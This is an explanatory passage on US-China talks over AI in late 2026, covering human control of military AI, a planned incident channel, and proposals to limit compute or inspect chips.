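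UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue, but it is uncertain whether that round took place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

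Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An agreement to destroy or inspect chips would need far more detail.

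Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose from a cap.

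Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said at the start of December that Washington was open to "a deal of some kind" with China. He was talking about the relationship in general and did not mention chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

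In an essay on November 30, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed principles for American AI legislation. One option was a legal limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He preferred to bar companies from training or deploying models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. His preferred law would let owners keep their chips, so there would be little for a subsidy to compensate.

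The two governments have yet to finish the groundwork even for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A chip subsidy would require the same kind of domestic reporting for every large cluster, and inspectors from the other country to check the reports.
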